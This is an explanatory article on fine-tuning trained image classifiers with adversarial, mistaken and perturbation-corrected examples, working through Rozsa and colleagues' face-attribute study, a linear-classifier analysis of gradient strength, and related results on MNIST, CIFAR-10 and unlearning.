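# Fine-tuning trained classifiers on adversarial, mistaken and corrected examples to improve accuracy

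## What was proposed, and where did the idea come from?

A family of methods aims to make a trained neural network more accurate by fine-tuning it on adversarial, mistaken or corrected examples. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short and at a low learning rate, so that each step changes the network only slightly. These methods are distinguished by the images they use: adversarial images, which the network classifies correctly until someone alters them slightly; mistaken images, which it gets wrong as they stand; and corrected images, which it got wrong until a small alteration made its answer right or nearly right. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) proposed three such methods in the last lines of *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, a study of face classifiers. They extended the study and repeated the suggestions in *Facial Attributes* (2018), but tested none of the three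 in either version.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input, here an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the network is wrong. The scores depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the scores are from the label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. A network has converged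 when more epochs no longer reduce its error on images held out of training.

One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image. This input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and how strongly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation over the image to find hardly perceptible changes that made a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They named the altered images adversarial examples. For an image $x$, they looked for the shortest change $r$ that makes the network assign $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, and even their approximation needed many gradient computations per image.

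Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the cost to a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

to the image, so that every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It works because small changes add up. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average size $m$, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ although no single pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 178 by 218 pixels, the format in the face study, has 116,412 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same sum to defeat them, and on GoogLeNet, a large image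 classifier of the time, they changed the predicted class of a photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Subtracting $\eta$ instead of adding it lowers the loss, and so pushes the network towards the labelled class.

The method fixes the size of the change in advance and doesn't search for the smallest one that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast. A line search can then find the smallest change that works in the same direction. It takes larger and larger steps until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halves the interval containing the crossing point. A smaller change may well work in some other direction.

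Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images under a stated attack with a stated perturbation limit. The two can differ widely for the same network. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured a network with 95.41% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.00% robust accuracy when an attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The three remedies concern ordinary performance, so clean accuracy matters most for them.

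Researchers have trained classifiers on adversarial examples since about the time the term was coined. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them in during the main training run and reported a first encouraging result on handwritten digits. They likened the method to hard-negative mining, an established practice in computer vision of collecting the training examples a model handles badly and training again with more weight on them. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, instead fine-tuned networks that were already trained, and they added "hard positives", made by multiplying an adversarial perturbation by a constant of 1 or more. The resulting image lies at or beyond the point where the network's class flips, but a human would still give it the same label. They reported that this improved robustness. All three also worked on the face study, whose closing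 suggestions build on this method.

### The reverse question

The face study uses CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face images, about 160,000 of them for training. Each image has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "Male", "Young", "Big Nose" and "Wearing Lipstick". Rozsa and colleagues trained a separate 16-layer network for each attribute to output +1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent. The sign of the output determines the network's answer. The networks converged after two to ten epochs, depending on the attribute. Their average error on test images was 9.20%, compared with 19.96% for a rule that always gives the more common answer.

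Earlier work had started from images that a network classifies correctly and looked for small changes that spoil the answer. Rozsa and colleagues asked whether there are also wrongly classified images that a small change would put right. They called such an image a natural adversarial image. In the notation of the 2018 version, an image $x'$ with label $y$ is one if some perturbation $\eta'$ exists such that

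$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad f(x' + \eta') = y, \qquad S(x' + \eta', x') \geq \tau.$$

The first two conditions are the usual definition of an adversarial example with the two images swapped. The third keeps the change imperceptible. (The 2016 paper printed this last inequality the wrong way round.)

$S$ is the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). Rozsa and colleagues introduced it in the paper on hard positives because the usual pixel-by-pixel distances match human perception badly. For example, a tiny shift of the whole picture produces a large distance along every sharp edge. PASS first aligns the altered image with the original, which cancels small shifts and rotations, and then compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. Identical images score 1. The face study set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95, following earlier work on image quality. It includes no check with human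 viewers, so "imperceptible" here means only a score of at least 0.95.

Rozsa and colleagues found the perturbations with the fast gradient sign method (FGS in the table below) and their own technique, fast flipping attribute (FFA). FFA doesn't require a label. It pushes the network's output towards zero, where the decision flips, and changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the most influential pixels change most. They used each method in two forms, a line search along one fixed direction and a slower iterative form that recomputes the gradient after every small step.

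The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from the training set and tried to flip all 40 decisions on each. The separate networks had got 36,210 of these 40,000 decisions right and 3,790 wrong. This 9.5% error rate was no better than their error rate on the test set, so the networks had not memorised their training data. The 2018 version added a joint network, MOON, which predicts all 40 attributes at once and makes slightly fewer mistakes (9.06% on the test set).

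| Network | Search | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate networks | FGS, line search | 59.2% of 3,790 | 23.0% of 36,210 |
| 40 separate networks | FFA, line search | 72.6% of 3,790 | 36.6% of 36,210 |
| 40 separate networks | FFA, iterative | 75.3% of 3,790 | 59.7% of 36,210 |
| Joint network | FFA, line search | 95.0% of 2,712 | 44.0% of 37,288 |
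| Joint network | FFA, iterative | 94.6% of 2,712 | 73.8% of 37,288 |

Most mistakes are natural adversarial cases, and mistakes are easier to flip than correct decisions, by about a factor of two with the line search. The gap is much smaller with the iterative search, which finds many more ways to spoil correct answers but hardly any new ways to repair wrong ones, so some of the gap comes from the weakness of the line search. The rest is probably because an image that the network gets wrong even after training on it is likely to lie close to the decision boundary. This is a guess, since Rozsa and colleagues did not report margins.

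The similarity threshold had little effect on how many mistakes were corrected. The FFA line search corrected 68.5% of them at a stricter PASS of 0.99 and 75.0% with no similarity requirement. For the remaining quarter, the search found no crossing at any distance. Failure rates also varied widely across attributes. Most images were easy to flip on "Big Nose" and "Young", but neither method produced a single adversarial example on the separate networks for "Wavy Hair" and "Wearing Necklace".

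It is tempting to read a figure like 95% as a sign that the network almost had the right answer. An experiment by Tao and colleagues speaks against that. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels, so that its clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Small perturbations towards the true class raised its accuracy to 100.0%. If a network that has learned next to nothing about the true classes is fully correctable, then correctability mostly measures how sensitive the output is to the input. (In the face study, too, "wrong" only means that the decision disagrees with CelebA's label, and not all of those labels are right.)

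### Why more training did not help

Rozsa and colleagues found that further training left most natural adversarial cases wrong, even though an imperceptible change to the image is enough to correct them. One would expect a small change to the parameters to be enough as well, and further training should find it. They ran the same 1,000 images through the separate networks as they had been after only two epochs, and FFA with a line search found 2,918 natural adversarial cases. The converged networks classified 1,048 of these (36%) correctly. Of the 64% that were still wrong, 1,639 (56% of the original cases) were still natural adversarial cases, and 231 could no longer be corrected imperceptibly by the search. Another 1,114 decisions had become natural adversarial cases, for a total of 2,753.

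This comparison is limited because some networks got little further training. The networks converged after two to ten epochs, and the "Narrow Eyes" network, which had already converged at two, got none. The published counts are sums over all 40 attributes, so readers can't separate the networks that trained much longer from those that barely changed. Average test error fell only from 9.78% to 9.20% over the same period. Still, the result shows that a few more passes over the same images, with the same loss, leave most of these mistakes in place.

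Rozsa and colleagues called this surprising in the 2016 paper but did not explain it. In the 2018 version, they offered an explanation based on convolution kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across the whole image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. A perturbation can change only a few pixels next to an eye, but a change to a kernel alters the response at every position in every image. To imitate a highly local correction, training would have to find a kernel change that does the right thing at one spot and little harm everywhere else, while fitting the same weights to the other 160,000 training images. The argument is reasonable, but they ran no experiment to test it, such as comparing convolutional layers with layers that do not share weights across positions.

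### The three remedies

Both versions of the paper end with one sentence on how future work might improve the networks' overall performance. It suggests fine-tuning the trained networks with any of the following:

- adversarial samples or hard positives;
- corrected natural adversarial samples;
- natural adversarial samples with perturbations smaller than correction would need.

In an invented example, the "Male" network gives one photograph of a man an output of +0.4 (right) and another an output of −0.3 (wrong). Perturbing the first photograph until its output drops just below zero gives an adversarial example, and perturbing it further gives a hard positive. Perturbing the second until its output rises just above zero gives a corrected example. Stopping earlier, at −0.15 for instance, gives a partly corrected example, which the network still gets wrong, but by less. The label for fine-tuning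 would presumably stay "Male" in every case, since a human would see the same man.

The sentence leaves open how many such images to use, whether to mix them with ordinary ones, what learning rate to choose, and whether to recompute the perturbations as the network changes. It also gives no reason why any of the three remedies should work. The reasoning was probably that altered versions of the mistaken images might correct the networks, since the unaltered images had failed to. Of the three remedies, only fine-tuning on adversarial examples and hard positives had a precedent at the time, in the authors' own earlier work.

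### Other meanings of "natural adversarial example"

The term has since taken on other meanings. The most common one now comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which uses it for unmodified photographs that fool classifiers. The researchers downloaded large numbers of images for 200 classes, removed every image that a pair of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the correct class, and picked clear, single-object pictures by hand from the rest. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly images to 80. The resulting test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. A DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, while the graduate students who checked the images classified about 90% correctly.

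These are real mistakes on real inputs, as in the face study, but the definition doesn't require that a small perturbation could correct them. The selection also favours scenes that are hard for visible reasons. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) traced many of the errors to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. When they used an object detector to locate the object first, one network's accuracy rose from 5.85% to 22.31%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A-style photographs would thus be training on hard images, which differs from training on images that an imperceptible change would correct.

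A third usage covers images made by a generative model. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator that turns short vectors into realistic images. They found the vector for a given image, then searched nearby vectors until the generated image changed the classifier's answer. Here "natural" means that the result looks like something from the real world, such as a handwritten 5 with a fainter vertical stroke that the classifier reads as a 3. More recent work does the same with diffusion models, the technique behind current image generators. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use them to produce such images in unlimited numbers, and *NatADiff* (2025) steers generation so that the output resembles ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) still uses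 the term this way.

Some work on the original idea uses a different name. Tao and colleagues define "hypocritical examples" as misclassified inputs that a bounded perturbation causes the model to classify correctly. These are the face study's corrected examples, with a limit on pixel changes in place of PASS. Tao and colleagues were concerned about security, because someone could perturb a test set this way so that a bad model passes its evaluation.

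## What does a perturbed example teach a network that has already converged?

In the face study, further training on the same images left most of the correctable mistakes in place. The three remedies use altered images instead. Each training step updates the parameters using the sum of the gradients from the images in the batch. In a converged network, these gradients roughly cancel over the whole training set, because the few misclassified images have large gradients and the many correctly classified ones have small gradients that point mostly the other way. Another epoch therefore changes little. Rozsa and colleagues stopped training when the error on held-out images stopped falling, however, which can happen well before the gradients balance. Replacing some of the images with perturbed versions upsets the balance by changing the size and direction of their gradients. For a linear classifier,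 one can calculate both exactly.

### Strength and direction in a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the classifier answers with the sign of a weighted sum of pixel values, $w \cdot x$. The margin is then $m = y \, (w \cdot x)$. The logistic loss, the standard choice for such a classifier, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its slope with respect to the margin is $-s(-m)$, where $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ is therefore

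$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \, s(-m) \, y \, x.$$

Each image adds a multiple of itself to the weights, with the sign of its label. The factor $s(-m)$ is the strength of the pull, and it equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. It is close to 0 for a confident right answer, exactly one half on the decision boundary, and close to 1 for a confident mistake. (With more than two classes, one minus the probability of the labelled class does the same job.)

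A perturbation $\eta$ moves the margin from $m$ to $m' = m + y \, (w \cdot \eta)$, and the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \, s(-m') \, (y \, x + y \, \eta).$$

The update for the perturbed image differs from the unperturbed one in its strength, which is now $s(-m')$, and in its direction, which has an extra term, $y \, \eta$. The dot product of $w$ with that term is $m' - m$, the change in margin. This is negative when the perturbation opposes the label, so the extra term shortens the weight vector, and it lengthens the vector when the perturbation favours the label. The size of this effect per unit of learning rate is $s(-m')(m' - m)$.

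The table shows this calculation for an image the classifier gets right with a margin of 2 and one it gets wrong with a margin of −1.

| Image | Margin | Strength of pull | Perturbation's effect on the length of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unperturbed | 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Perturbed against its label, still correct | 1 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | −0.2 | 0.55 | −1.21 |
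| Hard positive, far past the boundary | −2.4 | 0.92 | −4.03 |
| Mistake, unperturbed | −1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Partly corrected | −0.5 | 0.62 | +0.31 |
| Barely corrected | 0.2 | 0.45 | +0.54 |
| Strongly corrected | 2 | 0.12 | +0.36 |

Perturbing a correctly classified image against its label makes the classifier learn more from an image it had almost stopped learning from. The image's training signal more than doubles even if the predicted class doesn't change, and it becomes nearly eight times as strong for the hard positive. A mistake already gives one of the strongest signals in the training set, and each step towards the right answer weakens it. A partly corrected example keeps 85% of the raw mistake's signal, a barely corrected one 62%, and a strongly corrected one 16%, which is no more than any other image with a margin of 2. At the decision boundary, adversarial and corrected examples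 give equally strong signals, and only the directions of their perturbations differ.

How much the change of direction matters depends on how one makes the perturbation. FFA, the face study's own method, changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which in a linear classifier means in proportion to $w$. For a corrected example, the extra term $y \, \eta$ is then $c \, w$ for some positive $c$, and the new weight vector points in the same direction as

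$$w + \frac{\alpha \, s(-m')}{1 + \alpha \, s(-m') \, c} \; y \, x.$$

This is exactly where a step on the uncorrected mistake would have pointed, had the learning rate been lower. The length of $w$ has no effect on the sign of $w \cdot x$, so the two classifiers make the same decisions. In this simplest case a corrected example therefore teaches what the raw mistake teaches, only less of it. With a negative $c$ the same algebra covers adversarial examples, which act like the original correct images at a higher learning rate. (The length does matter for later steps. A longer $w$ scales up every margin, so that images on the right side pull even less and images on the wrong side pull more.)

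The fast gradient sign method behaves differently because its perturbation is the same size for every pixel. Perturbing against the label moves every weight towards zero by $\alpha \, s(-m') \, \epsilon$, and perturbing towards the label moves every weight away from zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.001, a weight of 1 changes by 0.1% and a weight of 0.01 changes by 10%. Label-opposing perturbations therefore remove weak features first. Corrected examples strengthen every feature the classifier already uses, and the weakest grow most in proportion to their size. The training data did little to determine some of these weak weights, so strengthening them seems more likely to add noise than to correct errors.

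A weaker pull from mistakes helps when the label is wrong. A mislabelled image usually has a negative margin and pulls the network hard in a harmful direction, and perturbing the image towards its wrong label reduces the damage. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) analyses training that perturbs some images against their labels and others towards them (anti-adversarial perturbation). It concludes that the combination can give a better tradeoff between robustness and generalisation than standard adversarial training, and names noisy labels and classes of very unequal size as the two typical cases. This fits the calculation above. It also suggests that the value of corrected examples depends on how many of the network's "mistakes" are really labelling errors, a number nobody has reported for CelebA. However, the paper claims an advantage over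 standard adversarial training, whereas the relevant baseline for a converged network is the network before fine-tuning.

### The same effects in deep networks

In a deep network, a perturbation changes the activations in every layer, so it can do more than reweight the images. For small perturbations there is still a simple approximation. To first order, the loss on a perturbed image is

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J.$$

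If each pixel value may move by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation that raises this most is the fast gradient sign one, and it adds $\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x J\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. (With a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the Euclidean length of the gradient takes its place.) The best perturbation towards the label subtracts the same quantity. The two kinds of fine-tuning then minimise, approximately,

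$$J + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x J\| \quad \text{(against the label)}, \qquad J - \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x J\| \quad \text{(towards the label)}.$$

Fine-tuning on label-opposing perturbations penalises a network whose loss changes quickly when the image changes. Fine-tuning on label-favouring ones rewards it.

Both effects from the linear case appear in this formula. For two classes and logistic loss, the size of the input gradient is $s(-m)$ times the size of the gradient of the margin. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to the image or by raising the margin, which also reduces the plain loss. With the minus sign, the penalty becomes a reward, which fine-tuning can increase by making the margin more sensitive or by lowering the margin, which increases the plain loss. This conflict with the plain loss corresponds to the weaker pull of corrected examples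 in the linear case, and the increase in sensitivity corresponds to the longer weight vector.

Even in the linear classifier, the approximation is accurate only for small changes in margin. For the partly corrected example in the table, it predicts a loss of 0.95, close to the true value of 0.97. For the adversarial example just past the boundary, it predicts 0.39 when the true value is 0.80, because the loss curve is nearly flat at a margin of 2 and steepens as the margin falls. For the strongly corrected example it predicts −0.88, but a logistic loss can't be negative. A deep network adds curvature of its own. The formula also assumes that the program recomputes the perturbations at every step. If the perturbed images are prepared once and reused for several epochs, as the face study's proposal seems to envisage, the formula describes only the beginning of the run, because the network changes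 and the stored perturbations no longer point along its gradients.

### The squared loss of the face networks

Rozsa and colleagues trained their main networks on a squared loss, $(f(x) - y)^2$, with labels of +1 and −1 and a decision threshold of zero. They preferred it to the usual losses because they regarded attributes as continuous. With this loss, the size of an image's gradient with respect to the output is proportional to its residual, the distance between the output and the label.

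In the earlier invented example, the "Male" network gave a photograph of a man an output of −0.3, which leaves a residual of 1.3. Partial correction to −0.15 reduces the residual to 1.15, and full correction reduces it to just under 1. The line search always stops just past zero, so every example it corrects ends up with a residual of about 1, whatever its original output. For this photograph, that is 77% of the pull of the raw mistake. The photograph that the network got right, at +0.4, goes from a residual of 0.6 to just over 1 when a perturbation makes it adversarial. These results agree with the logistic case.

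Pushing a correction well past the decision boundary is wasteful under the logistic loss and can be counterproductive under the squared loss. The gradient of the squared loss is zero at an output of +1 and reverses beyond it, so training on an image "corrected" to +1.5 would lower the network's output.

The logistic numbers do apply to another set of networks in the 2018 version, for which Rozsa and colleagues retrained all 40 with a softmax loss. For two classes, this is the logistic loss on the difference between the two scores. Test error was 9.30%, compared with 9.20% for the squared loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. The FFA line search corrected 89.0% of the softmax networks' wrong decisions, compared with 72.6% for the squared loss. But the softmax networks had made fewer wrong decisions on the same 1,000 images, so there were slightly fewer corrected examples,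 2,573 instead of 2,753.

The strengths should also be read differently because they used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the strength of every image in a fine-tuning set falls to 62% of its former value, RMSProp soon cancels most of the reduction. It preserves the ratio of strengths between images in the same mix, for example between corrected mistakes and the ordinary images alongside them.

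### What information the perturbation carries

The calculations so far treat a perturbation as a shift along the network's own gradient, but they don't show whether that shift contains any real information about the class. If it were meaningless noise that happened to fool one network, strengthening the network's response to it would be useless and weakening the response would do no harm.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary data contains useful non-robust features. They call any function from images to numbers a feature, and a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. They took each training image, chose a target class $t$, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as $t$, and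 relabelled it $t$. To a human, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. The researchers trained new networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
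| Adversarial images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Since the visible content of the images didn't match the labels, most of the accuracy must have come from the perturbations. The last row is the harder test because every image of one class is given the same wrong label, so the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly but is misleading on the test set. The networks still learned enough from the perturbations to reach 43.7%.

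Ilyas and colleagues report two qualifications from other researchers. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version, a small amount of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the perturbed images. This can't explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where such features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. So some adversarial directions carry useful information about the class, but not all need to.

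Ilyas and colleagues labelled each perturbed image with the class that the perturbation pointed to. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples with their true labels does the opposite. If a perturbation adds non-robust features of a cat to a picture of a dog, the label remains "dog", and the network learns to rely less on those features. This can reduce clean accuracy, because the features are useful on ordinary images. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes, Ilyas and colleagues proved a result similar to the shrinking of weights in the linear case. Robust training left the estimated class centres unchanged but made the classifier less sensitive in certain directions, including some that help it on clean data.

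In a corrected example, as in the images Ilyas and colleagues used, the perturbation points towards the labelled class. Unlike in their images, the visible content also matches the label. A new network could presumably learn a good deal from such examples. But the perturbation is computed from the gradients of the network that will be fine-tuned, so it consists of features that network already responds to. Fine-tuning on it can increase the weight of those features, but provides no evidence about what the network was missing when it misclassified the image.

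The procedure also doesn't check that the features are good ones. Tao and colleagues used a small, untrained, fully connected network to perturb CIFAR-10 test images towards their true classes. The network's accuracy rose from 8.56% to 99.56%, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Those corrections can only have followed accidents of the network's random weights. A trained network is a much better source of corrections, but they will still mix useful features with accidents, and correction strengthens both.

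### What the label does

One experiment has compared different labels on adversarial examples during fine-tuning of a trained network. It comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a network behave as if certain images had never been in its training set. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial versions of a random 10% of the training images by running a 50-step gradient attack with a small limit on the perturbation, and doubling the limit until the predicted class changed. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs on these adversarial images, labelled with the network's mistaken predictions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis (2025), repeats the experiment.

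When they mixed these images with the full training set, test accuracy stayed about the same as with continued training on ordinary images. When they mixed them only with the 10% of originals, it dropped slightly. With the adversarial images alone it dropped further, but the network remained fairly accurate although every label was wrong to a human eye. They then replaced the adversarial set with four substitutes:

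- the original images with the mispredicted labels;
- the original images with some other wrong label;
- the adversarial images with some other wrong label;
- random points at the same distance from the originals, with the mispredicted labels.

All four reduced accuracy much more, particularly when the rest of the training set was left out. The comparison appears only as curves without printed values, so the exact difference in points is unclear.

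Their explanation is that the network already gives the mispredicted answer for the adversarial image, so the new label doesn't contradict anything it has learned. Fine-tuning then only has to adjust the boundary in the narrow gap between each original and its adversarial version. The linear calculation supports this. Flipping the label of an original image with a margin of 2 changes its margin to −2, and it then pulls with strength 0.88. A random perturbation hardly changes that, since a random direction in a space of thousands of pixel values is almost perpendicular to $w$. With its mispredicted label, an adversarial image just past the boundary pulls with strength 0.45, and one far past it, with the hard positive's true-label margin of −2.4, pulls with strength 0.08. The perturbation also points towards the new label, so it reinforces existing features as a correction would.

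The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning on adversarial examples is safe only with mispredicted labels, because none of the four substitutes pairs the adversarial images with their *true* labels. That pairing is presumably what Rozsa and colleagues had in mind, and it is normal in work on robustness. Judging by the linear numbers, the two cases seem very different for strong perturbations, since the same hard positive pulls with a strength of 0.08 under the mispredicted label and 0.92 under the true one. At the boundary, the two pulls are almost equal in strength but differ in direction.

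Preserving accuracy is also easier than improving it. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' main unlearning tests, networks fine-tuned on the 10% of training images chosen for unlearning, plus their adversarial versions, had a test accuracy of 91.67%, or 93.45% when the rest of the training data was available. Networks retrained from scratch without the 10% reached 94.33%. This is a good result for unlearning, since the aim was to reduce the network's confidence on the chosen images while losing little accuracy on others, but it is a small loss for someone who wants a more accurate classifier.

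## Does fine-tuning on adversarial samples raise accuracy?

In theory, fine-tuning on adversarial examples with their true labels could either raise or lower clean accuracy. In 2015 and 2016, three groups fine-tuned trained classifiers on stored adversarial examples whose perturbations were just large enough to change the classifier's answer, or somewhat larger. Most of the networks became more accurate, usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. Nearly all the networks were small even for the time, and only one group reports a control run on ordinary images. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later work on larger tasks often found that accuracy fell.

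### The hot/cold method

In their paper on hard positives, Rozsa and colleagues wanted many different adversarial examples from each image. The fast gradient sign method gives only one, since an image has only one loss gradient. Using the raw gradient instead of its sign gives one more, with the largest changes in the most influential pixels. Their hot/cold method can give one for every wrong class:

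1. Choose a wrong class $t$ as the target. This is the "hot" class, and the labelled class $y$ is the "cold" one.
2. Run the image through the network and take the class scores $h(x)$, before the last layer turns them into probabilities.
3. Build a vector with one entry per class: $|h_t(x)|$ for the hot class, $-h_y(x)$ for the cold class and zero for all others.
4. Propagate this vector backwards through the network to the pixels, as one would propagate the gradient of the loss.
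5. Use a line search to find the smallest multiple of the resulting direction that changes the predicted class. Pixel values stay whole numbers from 0 to 255.

If the backward pass is exact, the direction from step 4 is

$$\eta = |h_t(x)| \, \nabla_x h_t(x) - h_y(x) \, \nabla_x h_y(x),$$

which raises the hot score and (when the cold score is positive, as it normally is) lowers the cold one. For one handwritten 9, aiming at the highest-scoring wrong class produced an image that the network read as a 4, and aiming at the next one produced a 2.

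To make hard positives for training, Rozsa and colleagues multiplied the minimal perturbation from step 5 by 1.05.

### Results on handwritten digits

Their main test used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They trained three LeNets from random starts for 10,000 iterations (an iteration is one update of the parameters). They then fine-tuned each network for 20,000 iterations on adversarial images made from that network. They did this three times per network, with the images in a different order each time, which gave nine fine-tuned networks for each kind of image. They don't state whether they mixed ordinary digits into the fine-tuning sets.

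| Images used for fine-tuning | Error on MNIST test set | Error on adversarial test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, nine target classes, scaled by 1.05 | 0.673% ± 0.035 | 14.85% |
| Hot/cold, nine target classes | 0.683% ± 0.057 | 21.10% |
| Raw gradient | 0.697% ± 0.031 | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, five target classes | 0.723% ± 0.047 | 21.52% |
| Hot/cold, five target classes, sign only | 0.733% ± 0.032 | 29.29% |
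| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% ± 0.122 | 31.06% |
| One million affine variants (not fine-tuned) | 0.697% ± 0.021 | 48.35% |
| None (base networks) | 0.937% ± 0.110 | 64.21% |

Fine-tuning on every set of adversarial images lowered the average test error. The best result was 0.673%, or 67 mistakes on the test set, compared with 94 for the base networks.

Image diversity and scaling, the two factors Rozsa and colleagues credit, have no clear effect on clean accuracy. Scaling by 1.05 reduced the error by 0.010 percentage points, or one digit in 10,000, which is much less than the spread between networks. The raw-gradient set was less diverse, with only one example per digit (37,663 in all), but it gave a lower error than hot/cold examples with five targets and nearly the same error as those with nine targets (about 340,000 images).

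Scaling had a larger effect on the adversarial test set, where the error fell from 21.10% to 14.85%. That set contains equal numbers of 14 types of perturbed image, taken from all three base networks. Twelve of the types are hot/cold perturbations, including two that are scaled, by 1.05 and 1.10. Networks fine-tuned on scaled hot/cold images therefore had an advantage on this test, and the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

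The fast gradient sign images gave the weakest improvement. On digits they are also the most visibly damaged, because the method changes the empty background as much as the strokes. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, measured this damage on two similar LeNets using PASS, the similarity score from the face study. The average score was 0.41 for fast gradient sign examples and 0.75 for hot/cold examples aimed at the nearest class.

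### How much of the gain came from longer training?

Error fell from 0.937% after 10,000 iterations to 0.673% after 30,000. Rozsa and colleagues did not train the base networks on ordinary digits for another 20,000 iterations, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adversarial images and how much from the extra training.

Two other comparisons in the table do hold the length constant, and one of them is between the fine-tuning sets. Fine-tuning on the scaled hot/cold images gave accuracy 0.117 points higher than fine-tuning on the fast gradient sign images. But the fast gradient sign networks varied by ±0.122, and the nine networks in each condition come from only three independent starting points. I would call the difference suggestive, because it is in the expected direction but comes from too few independent runs to be sure.

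The other comparison is with three networks that Rozsa and colleagues trained for 30,000 iterations on a million affine variants, which are digits slightly shifted, rotated or distorted by a program called InfiMNIST. The scaled hot/cold images were ahead by 0.024 percentage points, or about two test digits, and Rozsa and colleagues say the difference is not statistically significant. With equally long training, hard positives did about as well as a conventional way of enlarging the training set. They needed only a third as many images, although each one requires a search with the network, while an affine variant takes almost no computation.

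The BANG paper's two regularly trained LeNets had test errors of 0.84% and 0.85%, which gives a rough idea of what ordinary training can achieve. The researchers had added a dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training, and found that it improved accuracy, so these networks are not a proper control. If a plain LeNet could also reach 0.84% with longer training, the gain from the best hard positives would shrink from 26 digits to about 17.

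### Similarity bands

Rozsa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on hard positives from one band of PASS values at a time. For comparison, the base networks had an error of 0.937%.

| PASS of the fine-tuning images | Error on MNIST test set | Error on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 2.32% | 8.28% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.34% | 5.17% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1.03% | 6.30% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.82% | 8.13% |
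| 0.90 and above | 1.14% | 13.90% |

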